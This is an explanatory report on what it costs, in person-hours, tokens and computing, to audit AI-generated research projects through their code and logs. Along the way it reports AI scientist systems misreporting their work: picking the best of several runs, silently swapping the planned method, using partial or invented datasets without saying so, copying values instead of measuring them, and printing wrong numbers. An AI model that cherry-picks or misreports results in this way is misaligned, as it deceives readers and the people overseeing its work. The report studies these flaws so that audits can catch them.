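# What it costs to audit AI-generated research through its code and logs, and whether audits can keep pace

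## What an audit of code and logs involves, and what its cost consists of

AI scientist systems use large language models to take a research project from idea to finished paper with little or no human help. Most of them work on machine learning, because experiments in that field run entirely on computers. Auditing one of their projects means checking the claims in the paper against the code the system wrote and the records from its experiments. Peer reviewers usually judge only the paper. An audit can find flaws that they cannot, but it takes more labour, computing and money.

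*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent example, The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. The system generates ideas and drops those too close to published work. It then writes and runs experiments, drafts a paper from its notes and plots, and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. One project takes from several hours to more than 15. In the version that starts without human-written code, the experiments form a tree in which each node is one attempt. For every node, the system stores the script, a written plan, any error message, the running time, the measured performance, the figures and a status of "buggy" or "non-buggy". At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from it.

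A finished project therefore includes the paper, code, data, result files, execution logs and the runs that the system discarded. The logs record what ran, with which settings, and what came out. The full record of the system's decisions, code versions and runs is called the trace. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept such records, including failed attempts, for 166 papers that their system produced in one public deployment, so that an outsider could determine which experiments ran, what they measured and whether the results support the claims.

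Early planning files also matter in an audit. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed. In one failed attempt, the plan called for a specific combination of two published methods. When training ran into time limits, the coding agent rewrote the script to use a simpler and more familiar algorithm. If that project had produced a paper, a reader would have had to compare the plan with the code to notice the switch.

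Many projects leave too little material to audit. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 repositories (folders of code and results) from an automated research system called AutoSOTA and had to exclude 92. For 79 of these, a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Another ten were missing source code, and three had no report.

### A flaw that the paper cannot show

Suppose an AI scientist system tests a new way to train an image classifier. The standard method labels 80.0% of the test images correctly. The system trains the classifier with the new method five times, changing only the random starting values, and gets accuracies of 78.9%, 80.3%, 79.6%, 83.1% and 79.1%. It then writes a paper about the fourth run, reporting 83.1% accuracy and an improvement of 3.1 percentage points.

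Every number in that paper is correct, and anyone who runs the code with the same starting values will get 83.1% again. But the log lists five runs with an average of 80.2%, so the improvement is about 0.2 points, far less than the differences between the runs. An auditor can find the other four runs in the log in a minute, while a reviewer who has only the paper cannot know they exist.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, call this post-hoc selection bias, and they tested whether real systems are prone to it. They gave the selection step of The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, but never picked it with the original scores. They also found runs in which a system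 had used only part of a dataset, or made up a synthetic one, without mentioning it in the paper. In one case the log showed that this was done to make training faster. When they gave an automated checker the logs and code as well as the paper, its accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. Checking the logs still won't reveal a flaw that left no trace in them.

### Four depths of checking

Audits differ greatly in how far they go, and a cost figure means little without the depth. This table sets out four.

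| Depth | What the auditor does | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | Reads the manuscript only | Whether the argument holds together, the text agrees with the tables, and the conclusions stay within the reported evidence |
| Reading code and logs | Compares the paper with code, settings, logs and result files, without running anything | Whether the code implements the described method, how many runs the log contains, whether a reported number matches the recorded one |
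| Rerunning | Executes the saved code or evaluates a saved model | Whether the reported number comes out of the supplied code and model |
| Repeating from the start | Runs the whole experiment again, including training | Whether the described training produces the result, and how much the result varies between runs |

Audits that read code and logs vary widely in effort. A light one, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), compares a report's function names, parameter values, citations and metrics with the files. It found no substantive mismatch in the one report it examined, but the paper notes that such a check does not replace an audit of each claim. *ScientistOne* (2026) goes further and has a language model read the method section alongside the code and judge whether the section describes the code faithfully. Shen and colleagues list seven flaws that an auditor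 can find without running anything, including results typed into a script by hand, a method that is missing from the code, a module that exists but never runs, and test answers that leak into training.

Reading the code cannot establish that it produced the reported numbers, since the system may have changed it afterwards. Someone has to run it to check. But a successful rerun can also mislead. Of the 96 repositories that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, and in eight of those 33 the code departed from what the report claimed. In the invented example, rerunning the fourth training run would likewise confirm the misleading 83.1%. Auditors who rerun the code therefore still need the shallower checks.

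Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may also rebuild a table from saved numbers without repeating any experiment. The auditor then learns only that the table matches those numbers.

Failed reruns are just as hard to interpret. One repository in the study by Shen and colleagues had a reported image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66 because the file that should have held the trained model held a web page. They classed the case as "blocked" and reserved "mismatched" for results that really disagree. *ReproBridge* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that rerun published experiments. A separate auditor traces each value an agent reports to its output file, the record of the run and the script. A crash or a numerical mismatch alone does not count as a violation. The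 auditor has to locate the file in which the violation occurred, for example where the agent copied a value without measuring it.

Repeating the experiment from the start is the only one of the four depths of audit that tests the training itself. It is usually the most expensive, and auditors often choose a shallower one. Dong and colleagues note that at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, an auditing agent read the training logs of some papers instead of repeating the full training run. An audit of any depth can still miss bad science, because the paper, code and results may agree while the experiment rests on a flawed assumption.

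Reproducibility researchers have long used a different scheme, which sorts studies by what their authors share. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes its four types: a written description alone, with code, with data, or with both. What authors share limits how deep an audit can go. From attempts to replicate 30 studies, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) estimated that 33% of AI papers by human authors are reproducible when only the data are available, and 86% when the code is available too. Without the code, a replicator has to write a new implementation. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) treats agreement between a new implementation and the original, on the same data, as a separate type of reproducibility. Reimplementation is a good test of an idea, but it gives little evidence about whether the original project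 reported its own runs honestly.

### The cost of one audit

The cost of auditing one project is a sum of five parts:

**cost = preparation + model tokens + computing time for reruns + human adjudication + correspondence with authors**

Preparation means collecting the files, installing the right software and obtaining the data. Providers bill the use of a language model by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Adjudication means a person deciding whether a flag (an automated report of a possible flaw) is right.

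Dong and colleagues' audit of 36 papers for the STAI-X 2026 conference had all five parts. The papers' authors did some of the preparation by filling in a checklist that gave the script, command, expected output and running time for each table or figure. One AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes checking each of the 133 tables and figures, and a second agent verified its findings. Running commands took 6.34 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per paper. Token records for this first round are missing, but a later reassessment of ten papers used an average of 13.09 million tokens per paper. An experiment that repeated the full audit on the same ten used an average of 25.13 million per paper. Human reviewers compared every agent-generated plot with the one in the paper and approved each request before it went to the authors. They raised 20 issues in ten papers. In one quick case, an author answered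 within six hours and the reviewer closed the issue within 15.

These parts grow with different things. A rough model, which ignores work shared between claims, is

**C = F + aL + n(b + r + qh)**

Here F is the fixed cost of preparing a project, L is the length of the trace, and a is the cost of having a model read one unit of it. The audit covers n claims. Tracing one claim to its evidence costs b, and rerunning it costs r on average. A share q of the claims are flagged, and settling one flag costs h, including any letters to the authors.

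The trace term grows with every discarded run. An auditor can limit it by reading selectively, as the system of Shen and colleagues does. It starts with the instructions, configuration files and main scripts, then opens only the code that bears on a claim. Selective reading works less well for the five-run flaw, because an auditor has to go through the whole list of runs to rule out omitted ones.

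Some of the work in an audit grows with the number of claims, as in the audit built into ARIS, a research system described in *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026). The audit first inspects the evaluation code, and the work this takes depends little on how many claims the paper makes. It then judges each experimental claim to be supported, partially supported or invalidated. Finally, a model with no memory of the project compares every number in the manuscript with those verdicts and the raw files. The last two steps take roughly twice as much work when a paper makes twice as many claims.

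Computing time falls between fixed and variable cost. One rerun may be enough to check a whole table of claims, while a single claim about a large trained model may take days of computing to check. The time limit often depends on the budget. *ReproBridge* allows 24 hours per paper, far more than the 30 minutes per table or figure that STAI-X allows.

Human time depends mostly on how many flags reach a person. At STAI-X, 85 of the 133 checks failed to produce output, but the agents judged that 68 of those failures required no action from the authors, often because the checklist already explained them. If every failed run had gone to a reviewer, the human workload would have been several times larger. Correspondence about flags may be harder for AI-generated projects, since the person who ran the system did not write the code and may not be able to explain it.

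### What it means for audits to keep pace

Audits can keep pace with the production of papers in two senses. In the stronger sense, auditors check every project to a stated depth. If AI scientist systems produce N projects a month and one audit costs C, this takes a monthly budget of N × C and enough people to handle the flags. In the weaker sense, auditors check only part of the output, but enough to put an upper limit on the error rate of the whole. For example, they might conclude that at most 15% of a collection contains a flaw that reading the code and logs would reveal. A reader would still not know whether any particular paper was flawed.

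Either sense requires knowing how often the audit is wrong. The true positive rate is the share of flawed projects that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound projects that it flags. The base rate is the share of all projects that are flawed. When given a paper, its logs and its code, the checker that Luo and colleagues tested had a true positive rate of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 30.0%, averaged over four kinds of flaw. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 projects, assuming a base rate of 10%.

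| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Sound projects | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 348 | 652 | 1,000 |

Only 78 of the 348 flags, or 22%, are correct. Treating the share of flagged projects as the error rate would give 35%, when the true rate is 10%. If 30% of projects were flawed, 53% of the same checker's flags would be correct, because there would be more flawed projects to find. A base rate of 30% is plausible, since Shen and colleagues found at least one inconsistency between report and code in 28 of their 96 auditable repositories, or 29%, though all of them came from a single system.

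The false positive rate also depends on how code is judged to be sound. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) counted scientific code as correct if it passed numerical tests written by scientists. A review of 20 flags that one model raised on code that had passed found some real differences between the code and its description, as well as contradictory instructions and tests too weak to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Some of the flags counted as false positives may therefore have been right, but the study did not establish which.

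## How many human hours one audit takes

Researchers have timed people reviewing papers, getting published code to run and looking for errors in it. None of these studies timed anyone going through the complete trace of an AI-generated project. Any figure for a full audit therefore combines measured times for parts of the work with assumptions about the rest.

### The steps of a human audit

The auditor first has to get the code to run, which can include fixing file paths that worked only on the original computer. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) timed five people with master's degrees in data science as they tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers. The papers were from machine learning and social science, and their experiments should all run in under 45 minutes. Participants worked alone in 25 sessions and with a coding agent,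 an AI program that writes and runs code, in another 25. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none with it did.

Next, the auditor looks for the script and output file behind each table. These can be hard to find in AI-generated projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents supplied a single script that reproduced all results, but the rest of the repository was spread across a disorganized set of folders. Even the right script may print several similar numbers. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 cases in which AI agents failed to reproduce published results, and in 18 of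 them the agent had computed or picked the wrong quantity.

Comparing the code's settings with the paper takes longer when the paper makes more claims. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) listed all the checkable claims in 60 papers and found 7,300, or about 122 per paper. At an assumed two minutes per claim, checking all the claims in an average paper would take about four hours, though many of them concern earlier literature or theory.

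How long an audit takes also depends on the amount of code, which can be small. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave an early version of The AI Scientist a 6,260-character starting program. The system's first round of changes added 529 characters on average, and later rounds added less, so an auditor comparing the two versions would have had little to read. In one project the plan was to test four values of a parameter, from two to five, but the code kept it at two. The system also never reran the standard method it claimed to beat.

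Searching the logs for unreported runs is the audit step with the least evidence on how long it takes a person. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments and checks. For each run missing from a paper, an auditor has to work out whether it crashed, was a test of the code or gave an unwelcome result. If we assume that a log lists 100 runs and each takes two minutes to check, the search takes three hours and 20 minutes. A system that labels its failed runs, as The AI Scientist does, would shorten the search.

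A successful rerun can go overnight with little attention, but if it fails, someone has to find out why. Yue and colleagues report that their software planned seven experiments for a paper on generating 3D city scenes. Only one finished at first, and two more finished after two rounds of repairs.

The auditor then has to decide what a discrepancy means. The city-scene paper reported an image-quality score of 368.72, where lower is better, but two reruns gave 392.46 and 390.18. Neither the reference images nor the evaluation settings explained the gap, so the software marked the claim as questionable, and a person had to decide. People also disagree about such cases. When two annotators independently judged 500 claims for the same study, they agreed on the status of 82.6%, and a third person had to settle the rest.

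Finally, the auditor writes up each finding with the claim, the file and the reason for the verdict. The studies that include this step did not time it separately.

### Reviewing with a prepared report

FactReview, the software that Yue and colleagues built, does much of this work before a human reviewer opens the paper. It extracts the claims and sends each to the relevant checks. Its components search the literature for earlier work that undercuts claims of novelty, check the derivations, compare the paper with its code, and examine the experimental design. If a claim needs a rerun, the software plans one, prioritizing core claims, and a user approves the plan and its estimated cost. The software then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, with a link to the evidence.

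Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, including 52 AI-generated ones from the Agents4Science 2025 conference. FactReview wrongly labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, given the same instructions. On the AI-generated papers, the rates were 8.4% for FactReview and 18.9% for Codex. FactReview also labelled slightly fewer of the sound claims as supported, 77.6% against 81.7% for Codex.

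AI-generated papers may also give an auditor more doubtful claims to resolve. Annotators judged 776 claims in these papers flawed or questionable and 615 supported, compared with 430 and 988 in papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These are not error rates for whole papers, because the annotators picked many of the claims for their importance or because of a specific concern.

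A separate test measured the effect on human time. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 of the papers, eight of them AI-generated. Three students reviewed each paper, one working alone, one with a report from Codex and one with a report from FactReview.

| | Alone | With Codex's report | With FactReview's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per paper | 95.6 | 33.7 | 24.8 |
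| Issues found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Minutes per issue (calculated) | 17.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

With FactReview's report, reviewers spent 74.1% less time and found 68% more issues. The measured time ran from opening the paper to submitting the review, so it includes reading the report and checking its evidence, but not producing the report. Each system had up to 60 minutes per paper to produce its report.

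The gain may be smaller elsewhere. The study counted only issues on a reference list, which annotators had built by correcting and extending claims that FactReview had extracted. Any other issues that a reviewer working alone noticed did not count. The comparison also leaves out wrong findings that reviewers may have adopted from a report. In another part of the study, participants accepted 84.6% of the findings that FactReview had added to the human reviews, so a person still has to reject some of its output.

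A reviewer saved about 71 minutes, and model use cost an average of $3.20 per paper across all 300. The literature search was the largest item, at $1.17. Only 14 papers had a completed experiment, and their total cost averaged $14.40, including $10.30 for computing.

Most of that saving did not come from running code, however. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. Missing files or other resources hampered 11 of them, and problems with the software environment hampered nine. Eight papers yielded a rerun that matched a claim's conditions closely enough to count as evidence. FactReview reads and runs code, but it works from the manuscript, supplementary files and repository, without the trace of the system that generated the project. It would miss the five-run flaw unless the repository contained the log.

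### Teams looking for coding errors

The largest timed comparison of people checking code used social science papers written by humans. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results from one paper, find coding errors and try up to two additional analyses to test the findings. The 12 papers came from leading journals, and three of the organisers had already confirmed that the code ran with minimal changes.

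Some teams were not allowed to use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they wished. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves. The organisers counted an error as major if it could affect the claims the paper tested.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
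| Mean minutes to reproduce them | 79 | 92 | 175 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Mean minutes to first major error | 147 | 129 | 192 |

Human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The times to the first major error are harder to compare because they exclude teams that found none.

These times are also per team. Human-only teams had 2.8 members on average, so if every member worked on the task throughout, 79 minutes amounts to 3.7 person-hours and 147 minutes to 6.8. A full seven-hour session comes to 19.5 person-hours, although teams could leave early.

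These teams reproduced a result in about half the time they took to find a first major error, probably because a team can run a script without reading it closely.

The result differs from that of the FactReview study, in which AI help let reviewers find more problems, but the two studies used different tools and counted different things. Brodeur and colleagues ran their sessions in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the participants had to direct the chatbot themselves. FactReview used a 2026 model and gave reviewers a finished list of concerns with evidence. Its reviewers looked for problems of every kind, mostly in papers without code, whereas the social scientists looked for errors in code. So FactReview does not establish that AI help now lets people find more coding errors.

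Nadgir and colleagues tested a newer coding agent on code and found that it halved the time needed to reproduce a result, but they did not count errors. They note that people who leave the work to an agent may understand the code less well. An exploratory analysis by Brodeur and colleagues found a pattern that may reflect the same problem. AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts were less likely to reproduce the results but found more errors. The teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, so differences in skill may explain the pattern.

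In the later journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues say the AI-led result is probably a lower bound on what AI can do. The human-only times should stay accurate for longer, since they depend on people and on the state of the code.

### Human effort on AI-generated projects

Beel and colleagues report about 3.5 hours of human work per manuscript, but that figure measures the effort of running The AI Scientist, not the time an audit takes. They spent 15 hours writing the experimental template and about ten hours thinking up starting ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. They divided these 25 hours among seven manuscripts and left out five hours of installation. A third-year undergraduate did most of the work.

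The ten hours put a rough ceiling on reviewing time, an average of about 1.4 hours per manuscript if all ten went into reviewing. In that time, the reviewers found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts, as well as the stuck parameter. The projects were unusually easy to check, though, because they used one small dataset and a simple algorithm that ran on an ordinary processor, and the reviewers had written the starting code themselves.

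Kirgis and colleagues worked with much larger projects. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model credit, and the two agents used hundreds of GPU hours. The experts who graded the papers knew the questions well from months of their own work, but grading still took days, which limited the study to two papers. The graders judged whether the research deserved publication at a top conference, which is a broader question than whether a paper's claims match its records.

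The research team also read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. This review came closer to a trace-level audit than any of the timed studies did, and it included the discarded lines of work. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

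Work on checking human-written code and replications offers two more comparisons. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites an effort in which 347 researchers tried to reproduce 110 social science papers, or about three researchers per paper. That is close to the team size Brodeur and colleagues used, but it is a count of people, not hours. The longest time comes from PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which AI agents write code to replicate published research and graders check the result against detailed criteria. According to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*, experts typically need dozens of hours to evaluate one attempt, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

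### Estimated hours by depth

The table gives person-hours for one project. "Measured" values come from studies that timed the task, though not always on AI-generated papers. "Inferred" values are calculated from a measured or reported time. "Assumed" values depend on a guess about at least one important part.

| Depth of checking | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | 0.4 (measured) | 1.6 (measured) | 3 (assumed) |
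| Rerunning one set of results | 1.3 (inferred) | 3.7 (inferred) | 8 (assumed) |
| Reading the code and rerunning the main results | 3 (assumed) | 7 (inferred) | 20 (inferred) |
| Auditing the full trace | 5 (assumed) | 15 (assumed) | 36 (inferred) |

The low value for reading the paper is the time the FactReview reviewers took with FactReview's report, and the middle value is the time they took without it. The high value allows for a long or difficult paper, but not for the days an expert may need to judge whether the research is important.

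The low value for a rerun assumes that one member of a human-only team did all the work in the 79 minutes, and the middle value assumes that the whole team worked throughout. The high value allows a working day for code that can't be rerun in a three-hour attempt, which happened in one in five cases when people worked alone in the study by Nadgir and colleagues. Repeating the training from the start would mainly add computing time, plus human time whenever a run fails.

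When the audit also includes reading the code, the middle value is 6.8 person-hours, the time human-only teams needed to find a first major error. A complete check may take longer, because there can be more errors after the first. The high value is the whole seven-hour session. The low value is the middle one divided by 2.11, assuming that a coding agent speeds up the search for errors as much as it speeds up a rerun.

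A full trace audit also includes searching for unreported runs, deciding on flags and writing the report. In the middle estimate, searching 100 runs at two minutes each takes 3.3 hours, deciding on ten flags at 15 minutes each takes 2.5, and writing the report takes two. This adds about eight hours to the seven for the code. The low estimate adds two hours for a project with ten runs, two flags and a short report. The high estimate is based on reading "dozens of hours" in the account of PaperBench as three dozen. Of these assumptions, the number of runs probably varies most between projects. At two minutes each, a log with 500 runs would take almost 17 hours to search, more than the whole middle estimate.

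## What an automated audit costs in tokens, money and time

AI agents can do much of the reading and rerunning that takes up a human auditor's time. The audit then mainly uses model tokens and computing time, though it still requires people to decide whether the agents are right. Few studies report token totals for whole audits. The most detailed come from the STAI-X 2026 conference, where repeat audits of ten papers averaged about 25 million tokens per paper.

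### How an audit agent uses tokens

An agent works in steps. At each step, the language model reads its whole context (all the text it is given) and issues a command, such as opening a file or running a script. The output is added to the context, and the model rereads everything at the next step. If the agent opens a file at step 5 of 50, the model therefore reads that file 45 times.

If the agent starts with B tokens of instructions and paper text, and each step adds s tokens, then K steps use roughly

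**T = KB + sK(K − 1)/2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an audit with twice as many steps can use almost four times as many tokens. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 3,000 at each step and takes 50 steps to check one table. Its context grows to 167,000 tokens, but the provider bills about 4.7 million, or 28 times as many.

Providers reduce this cost through caching. If the beginning of the context has not changed since the previous step, they reuse the earlier computation and charge less for that part.

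Running a program uses no tokens, but whatever it prints enters the context. Each failed attempt adds an error message, a correction and more output. *PaperRepro* describes an audit system for social science papers that limits this growth. Its agents see only the beginning and end of a long log, open long documents a few pages at a time, and edit scripts by replacing single passages. The system also divides the work among four agents, so each reads only what its task requires. Cutting out the middle of a log would be risky in an audit for unreported runs, because those runs may be recorded there.

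Simpler software can also read the same text many times. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) describes a program that fills in a reproducibility checklist for each of 168 papers. It sends the paper's full text with every question, so a 20-question checklist would use at least 20 times as many tokens as the paper contains.

Many audits add a second agent to verify the first. This verifier has its own context, so it has to read the claim and the evidence again. In the example above, a verifier that takes 20 steps adds about one million tokens. Running the whole check three times and taking the majority verdict would bring the total for that table to about 17 million tokens.

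The extra steps can improve accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared judging security warnings about research code in a single pass with investigating the repository step by step. The step-by-step method raised the cost per warning from $0.093 to $0.229 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and from $0.144 to $0.186 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both models became more accurate, and Sonnet 5 improved more.

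### The STAI-X 2026 audit

Dong and colleagues audited 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables) from the 36 STAI-X papers after acceptance but before publication, and the conference kept papers with unresolved problems out of its proceedings. A checker agent had up to 30 minutes for each result. A verifier agent corrected unsupported findings and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

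The agents' commands ran for only 6.34 hours, or just under three minutes per table or figure, partly because the agents skipped long experiments. Fully reproducing 68 of the 133 results would have exceeded the available time or resources. Six of those 68 still had a problem in the code or data that the authors needed to address. The code ran successfully for 48 results, but three of these also had such a problem because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

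After human review, 20 issues across ten papers went to the research teams. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were in one paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. In a second round of checks, the agent, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended closing 15 of the issues. For six of those, it had confirmed that the missing code was now there but had not reproduced the result.

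People had to settle the other five. They closed two without hearing from the authors again, including one where the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the code. The other three needed further explanations from the authors and more checks by reviewers.

This second round used 13.09 million tokens per paper, or about 6.5 million per issue, since papers had two issues on average. The median reassessment took 21.9 minutes.

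The first round's token logs were lost, so the best guide to its token use is the later experiment in which Dong and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same ten papers with GPT-5.6 Sol. That experiment used 25.13 million tokens per paper. The ten papers had 39 tables and figures in total, so checking each table or figure took about 6.4 million tokens. At that rate, the first round would have used about 860 million tokens to check all 133 results. This estimate assumes that GPT-5.5 used as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and that papers without issues took as much work as those with issues.

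To test whether the authors' checklists made a difference, the agents audited each paper three times with the completed checklist and three times with a blank one. These 60 repeat audits used about 1.5 billion tokens. With a completed checklist, the median audit took 40.1 minutes and the longest took 57.6. In 58.1% of assessments with a completed checklist and 71.8% with a blank one, the agents judged that the authors needed to act.

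On the 39 results, blank checklists led to about five more requests per round than filled-in ones. Reviewers have to spend time on each request, so a filled-in checklist can save them time. It can also direct the agents away from a flaw. One checklist had an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and all three audits that used it did so. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the paper's. The experiment counted requests but didn't score them against a list of known flaws, so it doesn't show which condition was more accurate.

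The verdicts also varied between identical audits. With completed checklists, the agents flagged 22 of the 39 results as needing action from the authors in one round, 25 in another and 21 in a third. Verdicts on individual results may have varied more than these totals suggest, since two rounds can flag different results and still reach similar totals. Taking a majority verdict from three audits would use about 75 million tokens per paper.

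### Converting tokens to dollars

Dong and colleagues give token totals without prices, and they do not separate input from output or cached from uncached input, so any dollar figure rests on assumptions. The estimates below use the price of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a stand-in for that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which may cost more or less. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which describes an AI reviewer that reads a paper and searches for related literature, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

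The estimates assume that 98% of the tokens are input, because an agent rereads far more than it writes. For the column with caching, they also assume that 90% of the input is cached and costs a tenth of the normal price.

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one table or figure | 6.4 million | $14 | $4 |
| Reassessing one paper | 13.09 million | $29 | $8 |
| Auditing one paper | 25.13 million | $55 | $15 |
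| Auditing one paper three times | 75.4 million | $166 | $46 |

For one full audit, 24.63 million input tokens cost $49.25 at $2 per million, and 0.50 million output tokens cost $6.03 at $12 per million. Caching reduces the input cost to $9.36 but doesn't change the output cost, so output's share of the tokens has a larger effect on the total when most of the input is cached. If output made up 5% of the tokens, the audit would cost $24 with caching and $63 without.

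At these rates, the first round of the whole conference would have cost roughly $500 to $1,900 in tokens. Dong and colleagues did not time the human reviewers.

Human time quickly costs more than tokens. *PaperBench* (2025) puts the cost of having an expert grade one attempt to replicate a paper at $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. At that rate, settling two flags would cost $50 if each takes 15 minutes, as the estimate for a human audit assumed. That is more than three times the estimated token bill with caching.

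### Costs of other audits

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) reports much lower costs for Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate one table from a paper. The agent sees the table with its numbers masked. The system runs the finished script in a clean environment and compares the output with the real table. A language model then checks that the script does not just copy saved results.

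With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Artisan averaged 479,000 tokens, $0.45 and 48 minutes per table. The median time was lower, at 27.9 minutes, because a few long experiments raised the average. Artisan succeeded on 44 of 60 tables.

That is about a thirteenth of the tokens that STAI-X used per table or figure, but Artisan was tested on easier papers. Baek and Pradel started with 114 software engineering papers and kept 23. They dropped papers that needed graphics processors (GPUs), took more than eight hours to run or lacked a packaged software environment. They had reproduced every remaining table by hand, and they stopped each of Artisan's attempts after 30 steps or $1. Artisan's tokens cost about $0.94 per million. At that rate, a STAI-X audit of one paper would cost $24, within the estimated range of $15 to $55.

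Flawed projects may cost more to audit than sound ones. Artisan's median cost was $0.32 when it fully reproduced a table, $0.67 when the numbers did not match and $0.78 when the script crashed.

Leaving out a check can save little money and make the results much less reliable. Without the model that looks for copied results, Artisan's average cost fell by only two cents, but the number of scripts that copied saved results rose from two to 21. Using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, cut the cost to $0.05 per table, but the number of successes fell from 44 to 19.

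An even cheaper agent, ArtifactCopilot, checks less of each paper. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, built it to decide which quality badges a paper's code and data deserve. It checks the documentation, sets up the software and runs at least one representative experiment, which need not cover all the results. Runs cost an average of $0.125 each with DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a low-priced model. The badge matched the human decision in 70.6% of cases, and all three runs on a paper gave the same badge for 32 of 60 papers.

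Three general-purpose coding agents in the same comparison cost $0.043 to $0.068 per run, but 8% to 17% of their runs failed, some because the accumulated text exceeded the model's context window. Wu and colleagues gave ArtifactCopilot's reports to human reviewers, whose decisions agreed with the report in 15 of 16 reviews. The reports may have been right, or the reviewers may have deferred to them.

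Agents can also read a paper's code without running it. In *ReproRepo* (2026), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 did this for an average of $1.28 to $1.53 per paper, depending on the group of papers. FactReview, which also searches the literature, cost $3.20 per paper, or $14.40 when it completed an experiment.

Volunteers bore most of the cost of the largest effort. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from papers at ICML, a machine learning conference. They produced 6,816 reports on 2,226 papers, about three per paper, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

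Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and all of it was allocated by the third day. The full $15,000 comes to $2.20 per report, excluding participants' time and their own spending on models and computing.

The event also shows why people have to check what agents report. Dong and colleagues write that the organisers withdrew one claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

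*VERITAS* (2026) describes an agent that fixes code while replicating a study and logs every fix with a severity rating, but someone still has to decide whether a fix changed the experiment.

### When training has to be repeated

The number of tokens an agent uses hardly depends on how long a training run takes, because the agent starts the job, waits and reads the result. But computing costs grow with the number and length of the runs. Repeating five ten-hour training runs on one GPU takes 50 GPU-hours, whether the agent needs 20 steps or 50 to supervise them.

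In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) price an hour on an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, at $2. At that rate, the five training runs would cost $100. GPU time would cost more than the estimated token bill for a STAI-X audit after about eight hours with caching, or 28 hours without.

Many papers would need such reruns. Salunkhe and colleagues had an agent check which materials were available for NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it fully verified, 33% came with code, data and trained models. Another 44% lacked the trained models, so rerunning their results requires repeating the training. A further 13% lacked code. STAI-X avoided most of these costs through its 30-minute limit, and the auditing agent at MLSys 2026 avoided some by reading training logs.

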